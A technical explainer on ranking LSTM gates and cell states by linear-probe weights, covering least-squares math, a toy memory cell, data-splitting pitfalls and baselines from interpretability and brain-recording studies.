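# Ranking the gates and cell states of an LSTM by linear-probe weights, and what the scores show

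## What an LSTM computes and what a linear probe reads from it

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for sequences such as sentences, sensor readings or share prices. It takes in one element at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the design, which is distinguished by multiplicative gates that open and close access to a stored value. LSTMs led sequence modelling until the Transformer, an architecture built on attention between positions, mostly displaced them. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) describes that shift and attributes continued work on recurrent networks to their ability to process sequences of any length with a constant amount of memory.

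A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that predicts a chosen quantity, the target, from a trained network's internal activations. The analyst runs the network on some data, records the activations, and fits the probe to them without changing the network. The fitted probe has one weight for each recorded activation, so an obvious next step is to sort the weights by size and treat the activations with the largest weights as the parts of the network that matter. For an LSTM, this gives a ranking of gates and cell states.

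Researchers now probe gates in LSTMs and in other architectures. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) trains probes on the gate vectors of Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, to see whether those vectors separate important from unimportant entries in a synthetic phone book. For any of these networks, the meaning of a ranking by probe weight depends on how the network computes the values being probed and how the probe combines them.

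### The six components

At step $t$ an LSTM layer receives an input vector $x_t$ and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$, and computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
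\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and training determines the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$. The documentation for *LSTM* in the PyTorch software library gives the same equations with two bias vectors per line, which add up to the single $b$ above.

The six vectors on the left are the layer's components, and each coordinate of a component is a unit. For example, the forget gate of cell 17 is one unit. A layer of 650 cells therefore has 3,900 units at every time step.

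| Component | Range | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate $i$ | 0 to 1 | Share of the candidate that enters the cell |
| Forget gate $f$ | 0 to 1 | Share of the old cell state that survives (1 keeps everything) |
| Output gate $o$ | 0 to 1 | Share of the squashed cell state that shows in $h$ |
| Candidate $g$ | −1 to 1 | New content on offer at this step |
| Cell state $c$ | unbounded | The stored value |
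| Hidden state $h$ | −1 to 1 | What the next step, and any later layer, receives |

Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate after the other gates because, on a continual stream of input with no resets, the cell state may grow indefinitely and eventually cause the network to break down. The gate's name is slightly misleading, since a high value means remembering. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015) compared variants of the architecture and found that removing either the forget gate or the tanh applied to the cell state significantly hurt performance on all three datasets.

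The cell state is unbounded only in the sense that it has no fixed ceiling. A cell's magnitude grows by less than 1 at each step, so a cell that starts at zero stays within $\pm T$ after $T$ steps. A cell that counts can still grow well past the range where tanh changes much. Between $c = 5$ and $c = 6$, $\tanh(c)$ changes by less than 0.0001. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on formal languages that require counting and found that this was a practical obstacle. The hidden state saturated too soon for the counts required, so a classifier reading $h$ could lose a count that $c$ could still express.

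The components of an LSTM overlap heavily in the information they carry, but differ in how much of it a linear probe can use. The three gates and the candidate are all functions of the same two vectors, $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. The cell state $c_t$ is determined exactly by $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $c_{t-1}$, and the hidden state by $o_t$ and $c_t$. Recording $c_t$ therefore adds no information if $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $c_{t-1}$ are already recorded. It may still help a linear probe, because $c_t$ contains the product $i_t \odot g_t$, which a weighted sum of $i_t$ and $g_t$ cannot in general reproduce.

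Papers also differ in the letters, order and ranges they use for these vectors, which matters when comparing rankings. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) stacks the four vectors in the order $i, f, o, g$, while PyTorch uses $i, f, g, o$, so slicing a stacked vector by the wrong convention swaps the candidate with the output gate. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a convolutional variant in which $i$ is the candidate and $j$ is the input gate. Its output gate goes through tanh, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

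### The probe and its least-squares weights

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features of each layer of an image network, without letting the fitting influence the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many locations. They used each probe's error to measure how well a linear model could predict the label from that layer. They did not rank individual features by weight, which requires more of the fit than measuring its error does.

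For a numerical target $y$ and a vector $x$ of recorded units, the probe predicts $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$. Ordinary least squares picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average of $(y - \hat{y})^2$ over the recordings. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$
w = \Sigma^{-1} s, \qquad b = \bar{y} - w \cdot \bar{x},
$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the units, $s$ is the vector of their covariances with the target, and bars denote averages. For a yes-or-no target, a logistic probe passes $w \cdot x + b$ through a sigmoid and minimises cross-entropy instead. It has no closed formula, but its weights depend on one another in much the same way.

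Most of the problems with rankings come from the inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$. If the units were uncorrelated, $\Sigma$ would be diagonal, and each weight would be the unit's covariance with the target divided by the unit's variance. But LSTM units are correlated, for the reasons above, so the inverse mixes all the entries, and a unit's weight depends on which other units the analyst included. A unit that is uncorrelated with the target can still get a large weight because it cancels noise in other units. Such a unit is called a suppressor.

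The inverse may also not exist. It exists only if no unit is an exact linear combination of the others and there are more recordings than units, so a joint probe on all 3,900 units of a 650-cell layer needs at least 3,901 recordings. Adding a penalty on the weights avoids this problem. Ridge regression, or an L2 penalty, adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the sum of squared weights to the error. This shrinks the weights, spreads them over correlated units and makes the solution unique, $w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}s$. The lasso, or L1 penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and tends to keep one unit from a correlated group.

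### A toy cell that stores one bit

Karpathy and colleagues call it "a simple exercise" to write down toy weights for a cell that tracks whether text is inside a quotation. An even simpler cell, with gate values set by hand, is enough to show what probe weights do. It stores one bit, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, over a delay. The cell state starts at zero, and two write steps each add the bit to it. The cell then holds its state for some waiting steps, and the output gate opens at recall.

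| Step | $i$ | $f$ | $o$ | $g$ | $c$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | ±1 | ±1 | ±0.076 |
| Write 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | ±1 | ±2 | ±0.096 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | any | ±2 | ±0.096 |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | any | ±2 | ±0.868 |

Every sign in a row matches the sign of the bit. The hidden-state values follow from $\tanh(2) \approx 0.964$, which gives $0.1 \times 0.964 \approx 0.096$ during the wait and $0.9 \times 0.964 \approx 0.868$ at recall. Real gates approach 0 and 1 without reaching them, but the example uses round numbers to simplify the arithmetic.

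Training can produce cells that work much like the toy cell. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined a language model with two layers of 650 cells and found two cells that store the grammatical number of a subject until its verb, as in "the boy near the cars greets". In both, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 for most of the words in between, and the output gate opens just before the verb. The input gate closes a step later than in the toy cell. Also, one cell stores singular subjects and the other plural ones, whereas the toy cell uses the two signs of a single value. When Lakretz and colleagues fixed the plural cell's activation at zero, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between fell from 92% to 48%, about the level of guessing.

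### Three meanings of "this part matters"

A part of the network can matter in three ways. It carries information if its value narrows down what the target is. The probe relies on it if changing the recorded value changes the probe's prediction. The network uses it if changing the value in the running network changes the network's own output. These are separate properties, but a ranking by probe weight tends to conflate them.

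A weight directly measures how much the probe relies on a unit. If unit $j$ increases by one and every other recorded value stays fixed, the prediction changes by $w_j$. This describes the fitted formula, but often not a change that could happen in the LSTM, since $c_t$ cannot change while $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $c_{t-1}$ all stay fixed. Yet people often read the weight as a measure of information ("the bit is stored here") or of use ("the network uses this gate").

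The three differ in the toy cell. At a waiting step, with the stored bit as the target, both $c$ and $h$ determine the bit completely, so they carry equal information about it. The gates $i$, $f$ and $o$ have the same values whichever bit the cell holds, so they carry none.

A probe fitted to $c$ alone has a weight of 0.5. A probe fitted to $h$ alone has a weight of about 10.4, roughly twenty times larger, only because $h$ is smaller; both carry the same information. When a probe is fitted to both together, any pair of weights with $2w_c + 0.096w_h = 1$ predicts the bit perfectly, so plain least squares has no unique solution. A ridge probe with a very small penalty gives weights of roughly 0.499 to $c$ and 0.024 to $h$, while a lasso probe gives about 0.5 to $c$ and zero to $h$. The hidden state still determines the bit exactly, so its low weight in these probes does not mean it carries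 little information about the bit. The forget gate never varies, so either penalised probe gives it a weight of zero.

The memory depends entirely on the forget gate, even though the gate carries no information about the bit and gets no probe weight. Setting $f$ to 0 for a single waiting step drops the cell state to zero, so $h$ is also zero at recall and the bit is lost. Setting $h$ to zero during the wait instead doesn't affect recall, provided nothing else in the network reads it at that moment. Trained networks can have similar forget gates. Karpathy and colleagues found trained cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which makes the cells nearly perfect integrators. Such a gate gives a probe little variation to use, however much the memory depends on it.

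The gates of a trained network can also carry a lot of information. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) fitted separate probes for grammatical number on five components of a language model with the same two-layer, 650-cell design in *Under the Hood*. On sentences where the model chose the right verb form, second-layer accuracy averaged 91% for the cell state, 90% for the hidden state and 86 or 87% for each of the three gates, against 50% for guessing. The gates score only slightly lower than the states, as one would expect, because every gate is a function of the previous hidden state.

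A component can also contain information that its average doesn't show. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, had earlier proposed that a forget gate tracks how much each new observation typically changes a forecast. They tested this on trained LSTMs and on GRUs, a related gated network, using simulated data with known true values. The average of the gate's 32 units had a rank correlation of about zero with the true values, because variation in the individual units cancels in the mean. A linear probe on all 32 units reached 0.86 to 0.94 on sequences not used to fit it. This shows that the gate contains the information, but not whether the network uses it.

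A classifier can read information from an LSTM's hidden state even if the LSTM was never trained. Dave and colleagues froze an LSTM at its random starting weights and trained only a classifier on its hidden state, to recognise strings of the form $a^n b^n c^n$. The classifier averaged 93% accuracy with randomly drawn counterexamples, compared with 99% for a fully trained network. Both averaged about 74% when the counterexamples were very close to the real strings.

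Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and found a measurable difference between the channels a probe relies on and those the network uses. Earlier work had fitted probes that predict the player's future moves from the hidden state. Taufeeque and colleagues instead identified the channels that represent those moves by inspecting them one by one. They report that the probes had put weight on these channels but also on others that merely correlate with them. Edits along the probe's direction for player moves got the network to take a chosen alternative action in 21% of cases, while edits to the hand-identified channels did so in 53%. For box moves the gap was small, 83% against 86%. Within the same network, a probe's weights can therefore be a decent guide to what the network uses for one target and a poor guide for another.

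*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) supports the same conclusion for rankings. In experiments that changed the top-ranked neurons of a multilingual Transformer, a ranking computed without a probe was more likely than a linear probe's ranking to select neurons the model uses. But it was less specific, and tended to also select neurons that serve other attributes.

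Lakretz and colleagues used probe weights to choose which cells to test further. They fitted an L2-regularised regression that used the hidden states of all cells to predict how deeply nested each word was in its sentence's syntax, and it explained 85% of the variance on held-out data. They then selected the few cells whose weights lay more than three standard deviations from the mean. Because correlations among the cells could distort those weights, they also switched the selected cells off together and checked whether the model got worse at agreement across an intervening noun. It did for most of the sentence types they tested.

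## Choosing the target, the time step and the activations to record

Before fitting linear probes to rank an LSTM's components, an analyst chooses what to predict, which components to record and at which time steps, whether to fit one probe or several, and which recordings to hold out for testing. Any of these choices can change the ranking.

### Outside labels, network outputs and future events

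The most common target is a label from outside the network, such as the grammatical number of a subject or the depth of a word in its sentence's syntax. These labels often correlate with something simpler. Words late in a sentence tend to be more deeply nested, so a probe for depth could do well by tracking position. Lakretz and colleagues removed this correlation from the data for their depth regression by sampling evenly from every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8. Some labels also have to be changed before a linear probe can predict them. For its probes of Mamba's recurrent state, *Beyond State Capacity* replaced the phone numbers in its synthetic phone book with one of 20 professions, so that the probe only had to choose among 20 classes.

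The target can also be the network's own output, for example the verb form to which a language model assigns the higher probability. This output differs from the correct label only when the network makes a mistake, so only those inputs can distinguish the two targets. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained a bidirectional LSTM to restore missing case endings in Basque. They fitted a linear probe to predict whether each word was grammatically connected to the nearest verb. In sentences with the verb *da* ("is"), the probe was right 70.2% of the time on words whose ending the network had restored correctly, and 56.2% on words where it had failed. Always guessing the more common answer would give 62.4%. Splitting the test data this way takes little extra work and gives a first hint of whether the probed information is related to the network's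 behaviour.

If the target is what the network was trained to predict, the top layer's hidden state $h$ has a built-in advantage. A language model usually computes its next-word scores as a linear function of $h$, so a linear probe can copy the output layer. Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019), in *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, fitted separate linear classifiers for the next word to 17 vectors in a two-layer LSTM. The classifier on the top layer's $h$ had the lowest (best) perplexity, 70, close to the full network's 66.5. The same layer's cell state $c$ was among the worst, with a perplexity several orders of magnitude higher than most of the others. Uniform guessing among the model's 14,787 words would give a perplexity of 14,787, so the classifier on $c$ may have done worse than guessing, which suggests that it was badly fitted as well as missing information.

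A third possible target is a future event. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed the cell states of a convolutional LSTM that plays Sokoban. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, or "never". Another predicted the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it, or "never". These labels depend on what the network does later, so they can be assigned only after the episode ends.

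A probe for future events might predict them from information about the board rather than from a plan. Bush and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to the raw observation, and the cell-state probes did far better. They also scored the probes with macro F1, which counts every class equally, because a probe that always predicted "never" would have been right on most squares.

### A new target changes only the covariance term

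In the least-squares formula $w = \Sigma^{-1}s$, the matrix $\Sigma$ depends only on the recorded units, and only $s$ depends on the target. With a fixed set of recordings, an analyst could compute $\Sigma^{-1}$ once and multiply it by a different $s$ for each new target. The same holds for ridge regression at a fixed penalty. A ranking of an LSTM's gates therefore applies only to the network and target used to compute it.

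The toy cell that stores one bit makes this concrete. Suppose the analyst records $o$, $c$ and $h$ at one waiting step and at the recall step, equally often for each bit. The input and forget gates are constant over these steps, so they would get no weight, and the example leaves out the arbitrary values of $g$. In the order $o, c, h$, the covariance matrix is

$$
\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.16 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 4 & 0.964\\ 0 & 0.964 & 0.381 \end{pmatrix}.
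$$

Three targets on these same recordings put three different components first:

| Target | Covariances $s$ ($o, c, h$) | Joint-probe weights ($o, c, h$) | Variance explained by separate probes ($o, c, h$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bit is stored (±1) | 0, 2, 0.482 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0%, 100%, 61% |
| Is it recall time (0 or 1) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.25, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| What to emit (±1 at recall, 0 before) | 0, 1, 0.434 | 0, −0.06, 1.30 | 0%, 50%, 99% |

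The cell state $c$ varies only with the stored bit and the output gate $o$ only with the time step, so $c$ ranks first when the target is the bit and $o$ when it is recall time. The hidden state $h$ gets no weight for either target, even though its sign gives the bit and its size gives the step. It ranks first only when the target combines the bit and the step in the same way $h$ does.

Trained networks show the same dependence. In *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) trained LSTM language models with 64 units on 16 languages. They fitted separate linear classifiers to predict grammatical properties of the current word, such as part of speech, case and syntactic role, from each of $h$, $i$, $f$, $o$ and $c$. In general, the input and forget gates did best and the cell state did worst. But some individual cell-state units closely tracked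 the number of words read so far, while no gate or hidden-state unit correlated strongly with it.

Both results are unsurprising given the LSTM equations. The gates take the current word as a direct input, and a word's part of speech is mostly a property of that word. The cell state adds up contributions from many steps, which suits counting but makes the latest word harder to distinguish from earlier ones.

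Qian and colleagues also trained a language model and a sentiment classifier on the same film-review data, with the same LSTM design. Part of speech was easy to decode from the language model's components, but the sentiment model largely failed to capture it. A ranking from one network therefore may not hold for another with the same architecture.

### Which components and steps to record

A ranking can include only the components that were recorded. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Giulianelli and colleagues probed the candidate $g$, so neither could have found that it ranked first, as it sometimes does in the toy cell. At the two write steps, $g$ equals the bit exactly, while $c$ is ±1 and then ±2, so a joint probe on $g$ and $c$ gives $g$ a weight of 1 and $c$ a weight of 0. A few steps later, $g$ can take any value, and only $c$ is useful. Changing the steps changes $\Sigma$ as well as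 $s$, so it can alter a ranking even more than changing the target does.

It is possible to record every activation, but the data quickly becomes large. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has three layers, each with six components of 32 channels. That makes 576 values per board square each time the layers run, and they run three times per move. Besides the usual six components, Sawatzky and colleagues recorded the products $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t \odot g_t$, which are the retained and newly written parts of the cell state. These products are worth recording when the question is whether information is old or new.

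The right time step to probe depends on the question. A probe at the step where the information arrives may only detect the input. A probe some steps later tests whether the network has stored it, and a probe just before the output tests whether the stored value is available for use. *Beyond State Capacity* recorded Mamba's state in the entries after the one it had to remember, to distinguish a failure to store it from a failure to retrieve it.

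Pooling recordings from many steps gives more data, but it assumes that one set of weights suits every step. This assumption fails in the toy cell even for a single component. A regression on $h$ fitted while the cell is waiting has a weight of about 10.4. Applied at recall, where $h$ is nine times larger, it predicts ±9 instead of ±1. The sign is still right, so a classifier would be just as accurate, but the regression would have a large error.

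The sign can also fail in a real network. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from activity at the subject, then tested it at later words. They used only sentences whose second noun had the opposite number, and left out the two cells that store number over long distances. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for perfect separation with the labels swapped. It stayed fairly high for several words, then fell to about 0 at the second noun. The remaining cells were encoding the number of the latest noun, so the classifier was reliably wrong about the subject. Classifiers trained on either of the two long-distance cells stayed accurate throughout. The cells that rank highest for "subject number" therefore depend heavily on whether the analyst records before or after the second noun.

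### One joint probe or several separate ones

With separate probes, each component gets its own fit, and the number of weights stays manageable. Each probe's accuracy on held-out data measures how well a linear formula can predict the target from that component alone, so the other components don't affect it. Separate probes don't show whether two components supply the same information, and their weights come from different fits, so only their accuracies are comparable.

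A joint probe fits all the components together, so its weights show what the combined formula relies on, and a component that is informative but redundant may get almost no weight. The last row of the table above is an example. Alone, $c$ explains half the variance of what the cell should emit. Next to $h$, it gets a small negative weight because it only serves to subtract the faint signal that $h$ already shows during the wait.

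Units within a component can also be fitted jointly or one at a time, and fitting them one at a time can miss nearly all the information. Foo and Chang compared each of the 32 forget-gate units in their LSTMs with the true size of the forecast revision. On data from a process that switches between regimes, the best single unit had a correlation of 0.03 with the target. A joint probe on all 32 units reached a rank correlation of 0.88 on the same data, so the information was spread over many units.

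To rank components, it is reasonable to fit both a separate probe on each component and a joint probe on all of them. A component that predicts well alone but has low joint weights is probably redundant. One that predicts nothing alone but has large joint weights may be a suppressor. The joint probe needs more data. Giulianelli and colleagues recorded ten vectors of 650 units, so a joint probe on all of them would have had 6,500 weights to fit from 1,000 training sentences.

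### Splitting the data by sequence

All recordings from one sequence should go into either the training set or the test set. Splitting at random by time step puts neighbouring steps in both sets. In an LSTM, neighbouring steps can be almost identical, because the cell state hardly changes when the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0. Many targets also stay the same throughout a sequence.

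Holding out random time steps instead of whole sequences can inflate a probe's test accuracy. In an extreme case, 100 sequences of 20 steps each have labels chosen by coin toss, and the LSTM's 650-unit cell state stays constant within each sequence but differs between sequences. The 2,000 recordings then include only 100 distinct cell states. Because there are more units than distinct states, a ridge probe with a tiny penalty can in general fit all 100 labels. If the analyst holds out a random 10% of the steps, nearly every test step has an exact copy in the training data, so accuracy is close to 100% even though the labels have nothing to do with the network. If the analyst holds out ten whole sequences, accuracy is about 50%. The probe's weights would still rank the units, but the ranking would reflect which units happened to tell those sequences apart.

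In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) fitted ridge regressions from each layer of GPT2-XL, a Transformer language model, to brain scans of people reading short passages. The early and late layers predicted the scans best with randomly shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best when the researchers kept each passage whole. Across layers, the scores from the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments, so the choice of split nearly reversed the ranking of layers.

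Feghhi and colleagues also built a set of features that contained no language and only marked which scans came from the same passage and lay close together in time. With shuffled splits, these features outperformed GPT2-XL and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. The problem can be hard to spot in published work. According to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, a later re-evaluation of such comparisons, only one of eight studies with shuffled splits clearly stated that it had used them.

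If there is only one long sequence, such as a sensor log, the analyst can cut it into contiguous blocks and discard some steps at each boundary. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compared shuffled splits, contiguous blocks and contiguous blocks with trimmed boundaries on two sets of brain scans from people listening to stories. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous blocks, and trimming lowered the scores further. An LSTM's forget gate gives a rough idea of how much to trim. If the gate stays at 0.9, about 1% of a cell's content remains after 44 steps. At 0.99, reaching that level takes 459 steps.

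Sequences can also be near-copies of one another. If a dataset contains several versions of a sentence that differ only in some words, all the versions belong on the same side of the split. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others from a separate set of levels.

Qian and colleagues trained their grammar probes on a random 90% of word tokens and tested them on the other 10%, so words from the same sentence could appear in both sets. This overlap probably raised the probes' accuracies somewhat. It is less likely to explain why the cell state ranked last, since it should most help the component that changes most slowly, which is the cell state.

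### Grammatical number in a two-layer language model

In the most complete study of this kind on LSTM components, Giulianelli and colleagues recorded $h$, $c$, $f$, $i$ and $o$ in both layers of an existing English language model, which gave ten vectors of 650 units per word. They labelled each recording with the number (singular or plural) of the sentence's main verb and fitted a separate probe to each of the ten vectors. They trained the probes on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb.

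They tested the probes separately on sentences where the language model preferred the right verb form and on sentences where it preferred the wrong one. These are the mean accuracies over time steps and several test sets:

| Component | Layer 1, model right | Layer 1, model wrong | Layer 2, model right | Layer 2, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state $c$ | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Hidden state $h$ | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
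| Output gate $o$ | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Forget gate $f$ | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate $i$ | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The label here is the correct number, not the model's choice. The two are opposite on the sentences the model got wrong, so the second-layer cell-state probe's accuracy of 0.65 on those sentences would be 0.35 if it were scored against the model's choice.

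The test sets are too small to support most of the ranking in the second-layer column ($c$, $h$, $o$, then $f$ and $i$). Each had between 50 and about 100 sentences. For an accuracy of 0.90 on 100 independent sentences, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$, and on 50 sentences it is 0.04. The one-point gap between $c$ and $h$ is much smaller than either. If each probe had its own test sentences, reaching two standard errors would take about 6,900 sentences per probe for a one-point gap and about 320 for the five-point gap between $c$ and $f$.

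This calculation is a rough guide. The published figures average over several test sets and many time steps, which adds data, although steps within a sentence are far from independent. All the probes also used the same sentences, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive. On 100 sentences, a five-point gap could mean that $c$ was right on five sentences where $f$ was wrong and never the reverse, which gives a two-sided sign-test p-value of 0.06. It could also mean that $c$ alone was right on ten sentences and $f$ alone on five, which gives a p-value of 0.30. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

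The division between states and gates is more convincing, because it appears in all four columns and is largest in the first layer, at five to eight points. The order among the three gates changes from column to column. The cell state is ahead of the hidden state in all four columns, but by only one to three points. All four columns come from a single language model, so they are not independent evidence. For this target, the data give some support to ranking states above gates, but little to any finer order.

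Averaging accuracy over steps also hides how much it varies between them. Accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb, and lower in between. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe on the second-layer cell state at each step and tested it at every other step. In the test sentences, the third word after the subject was a noun of the opposite number. On sentences the model got right, the probes trained at the subject and at the verb transferred poorly to other steps, while those trained in between worked well on one another's steps. They concluded that the model has a short-lived code for number around the subject and a more stable one for carrying it to the verb. On sentences the model got wrong, accuracy was already lower at the subject and fell below chance after the intervening noun.

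They also fixed the step at four words after the subject and tested each component's probe on the other components. The second-layer $c$ and $h$ had similar representations. This follows from $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, because the output gate is always positive, so each unit of $h$ has the same sign as the matching unit of $c$.

Their last experiment tested whether the network uses what the probes read. They fitted four probes, on $h$ and $c$ in both layers. While the language model processed a test sentence, they paused it after the subject and applied the probes. They then nudged $h$ and $c$ so that the probes' predictions moved towards the correct number, and let the model continue. For a logistic probe with output probability $p$, correct label $y$ and a step size of 0.5, the nudge is

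$$
x \leftarrow x - 0.5\,(p - y)\,w,
$$

so the units with the largest probe weights move the most. The model's accuracy at choosing the verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences. On nonsense versions with the same grammar, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%.

These results are evidence that the network uses the directions the probes found. But the ordinary set has only 41 sentences, and the number correct rose from 32 to 35. The nonsense set has 369 sentences, nine variants of each original, and the number correct rose from 261 to 279. The procedure also gives the network the correct answer, so the higher accuracy tests the probe's direction and doesn't show that the network has become a better language model. Because the procedure changed $h$ and $c$ together and never changed a gate directly, its results can't be used to rank the five components.

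### Brain recordings and the case for simple baselines

The cell state's lead over the hidden state was far larger in *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, by Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016). They used functional MRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time, with a scan every four words. They trained a 50-unit LSTM language model on the rest of the book, ran it on the chapter, and fitted a least-squares map from $c$ or $h$ to the brain activity. Their score is the cosine between predicted and actual activity, rescaled so that 0.5 means no similarity and 1 means the same direction.

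| Input to the linear map | Similarity |
|---|---|
| LSTM cell state $c$ | 0.862 |
| Average of word embeddings so far | 0.817 |
| LSTM hidden state $h$ | 0.612 |
| Word counts, weighted by rarity | 0.592 |
| Hidden state of a simple recurrent network | 0.508 |
| Random | 0.436 |

The average of the embeddings of all the words read so far (second row) covers about 89% of the distance between the random score and the cell state's. Word embeddings are fixed vectors, one per word, and averaging them involves no gates, memory cell or word order. This greatly weakens Qian and colleagues' argument that the result supports the cognitive plausibility of the LSTM's memory cell. The cell state looks remarkably brain-like when only $c$ and $h$ are considered.

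The cell state, the running average and the signal that functional MRI measures all change slowly. Qian and colleagues observed that the activity predicted from $c$ looked like a smoothed version of the real recordings. They used 20-fold cross-validation but did not say whether the folds were contiguous. If they were not, the closeness in time of training and test data could account for much of the score, as it did for the shuffled splits that Feghhi and colleagues examined.

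Qian and colleagues also retrained the language model with each gate in turn fixed at 1, producing a new network each time. Fixing the input gate lowered the brain similarity. Fixing the output gate lowered it sharply, and they suspected that the missing gate had disrupted training. Fixing the forget gate seemed to improve the score slightly. With $f = 1$ the cell state becomes a running sum of everything written to it, which is even closer to an average of the words so far. But removing the forget gate hurt performance in the earlier comparison of LSTM variants, so the gate's apparent importance depends on the target here too, even though no probe weight is involved.

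An untrained network is another useful baseline. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* that language models with random weights explained a significant amount of brain activity, and that the untrained LSTM did better than the untrained Transformers. Feghhi and colleagues found that two simple features, sentence length and the sentence's position in the passage, fully accounted for what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict in their data.

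Useful baselines for a probe on LSTM components are easy to compute: the current input $x_t$, a running average of the inputs, the position in the sequence, and the same components in an untrained copy of the network. Each should use the same kind of probe and the same split by sequence as the trained components. If the running average predicts the target almost as well as the cell state $c$ does, a high rank for $c$ may only mean that the target changes slowly.

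## Fitting the probe and putting its weights on a common scale

After choosing the target, the recordings and the split, an analyst can fit a probe and read its weights in five steps:

1. Compute each unit's mean and standard deviation on the training sequences only. In all the data, subtract that mean and divide by that standard deviation.
2. Fit the probe on the training sequences at several penalty strengths, and pick the strength that best predicts the validation sequences.
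3. Fit the final probe at that strength.
4. Measure its accuracy on test sequences that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Read the weights only if that accuracy clearly beats chance and the simple baselines.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) follows much the same order for models that answer questions about images. It standardises every activation with training-set statistics, picks the learning rate on validation images, and for most concepts takes the test images from a simulated town that appears in neither the training nor the validation set. According to the paper, most earlier work fitted probes to raw activations. Standardising changes the size of the weights and the effect of any penalty on them, and a ranking depends on both. It can't change whether a linear probe can separate two classes, because the weights and the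 intercept can undo it.

### Accuracy comes before ranking

Some unit will always have the largest weight, even if the probe has learned nothing. Suppose the target is a coin toss, and the analyst fits least squares to 2,000 independent recordings of 650 uncorrelated, standardised units. The weights are then pure noise with a standard error of about 0.027. The largest will be around 0.09, roughly five times the median size, so a plot of the sorted weights would seem to show a few important units. The probe would also explain about a third of the variance in its training data. Only a test on new recordings would show that the ranking is worthless, because there the probe's squared error would be almost 50% higher than if it had always predicted the mean.

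Accuracies for targets with different numbers of classes need a common scale too. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* uses

$$
a' = \frac{a - a_c}{1 - a_c},
$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $a_c$ the accuracy of guessing, and sets $a'$ to zero when the probe does worse than guessing. An accuracy of 60% gives 0.2 with two equally common classes and 0.5 with five.

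A probe with low accuracy can sometimes still rank the units. With enough data, a probe that explains 5% of the target's variance can have precisely estimated weights. Those weights rank the units only by their part in predicting that 5%.

### Rescaling a unit changes its weight and nothing else

Suppose unit $j$ is multiplied by $k$, for example because another program stores it as a percentage. Since

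$$
w_j x_j = \frac{w_j}{k}\,(k x_j),
$$

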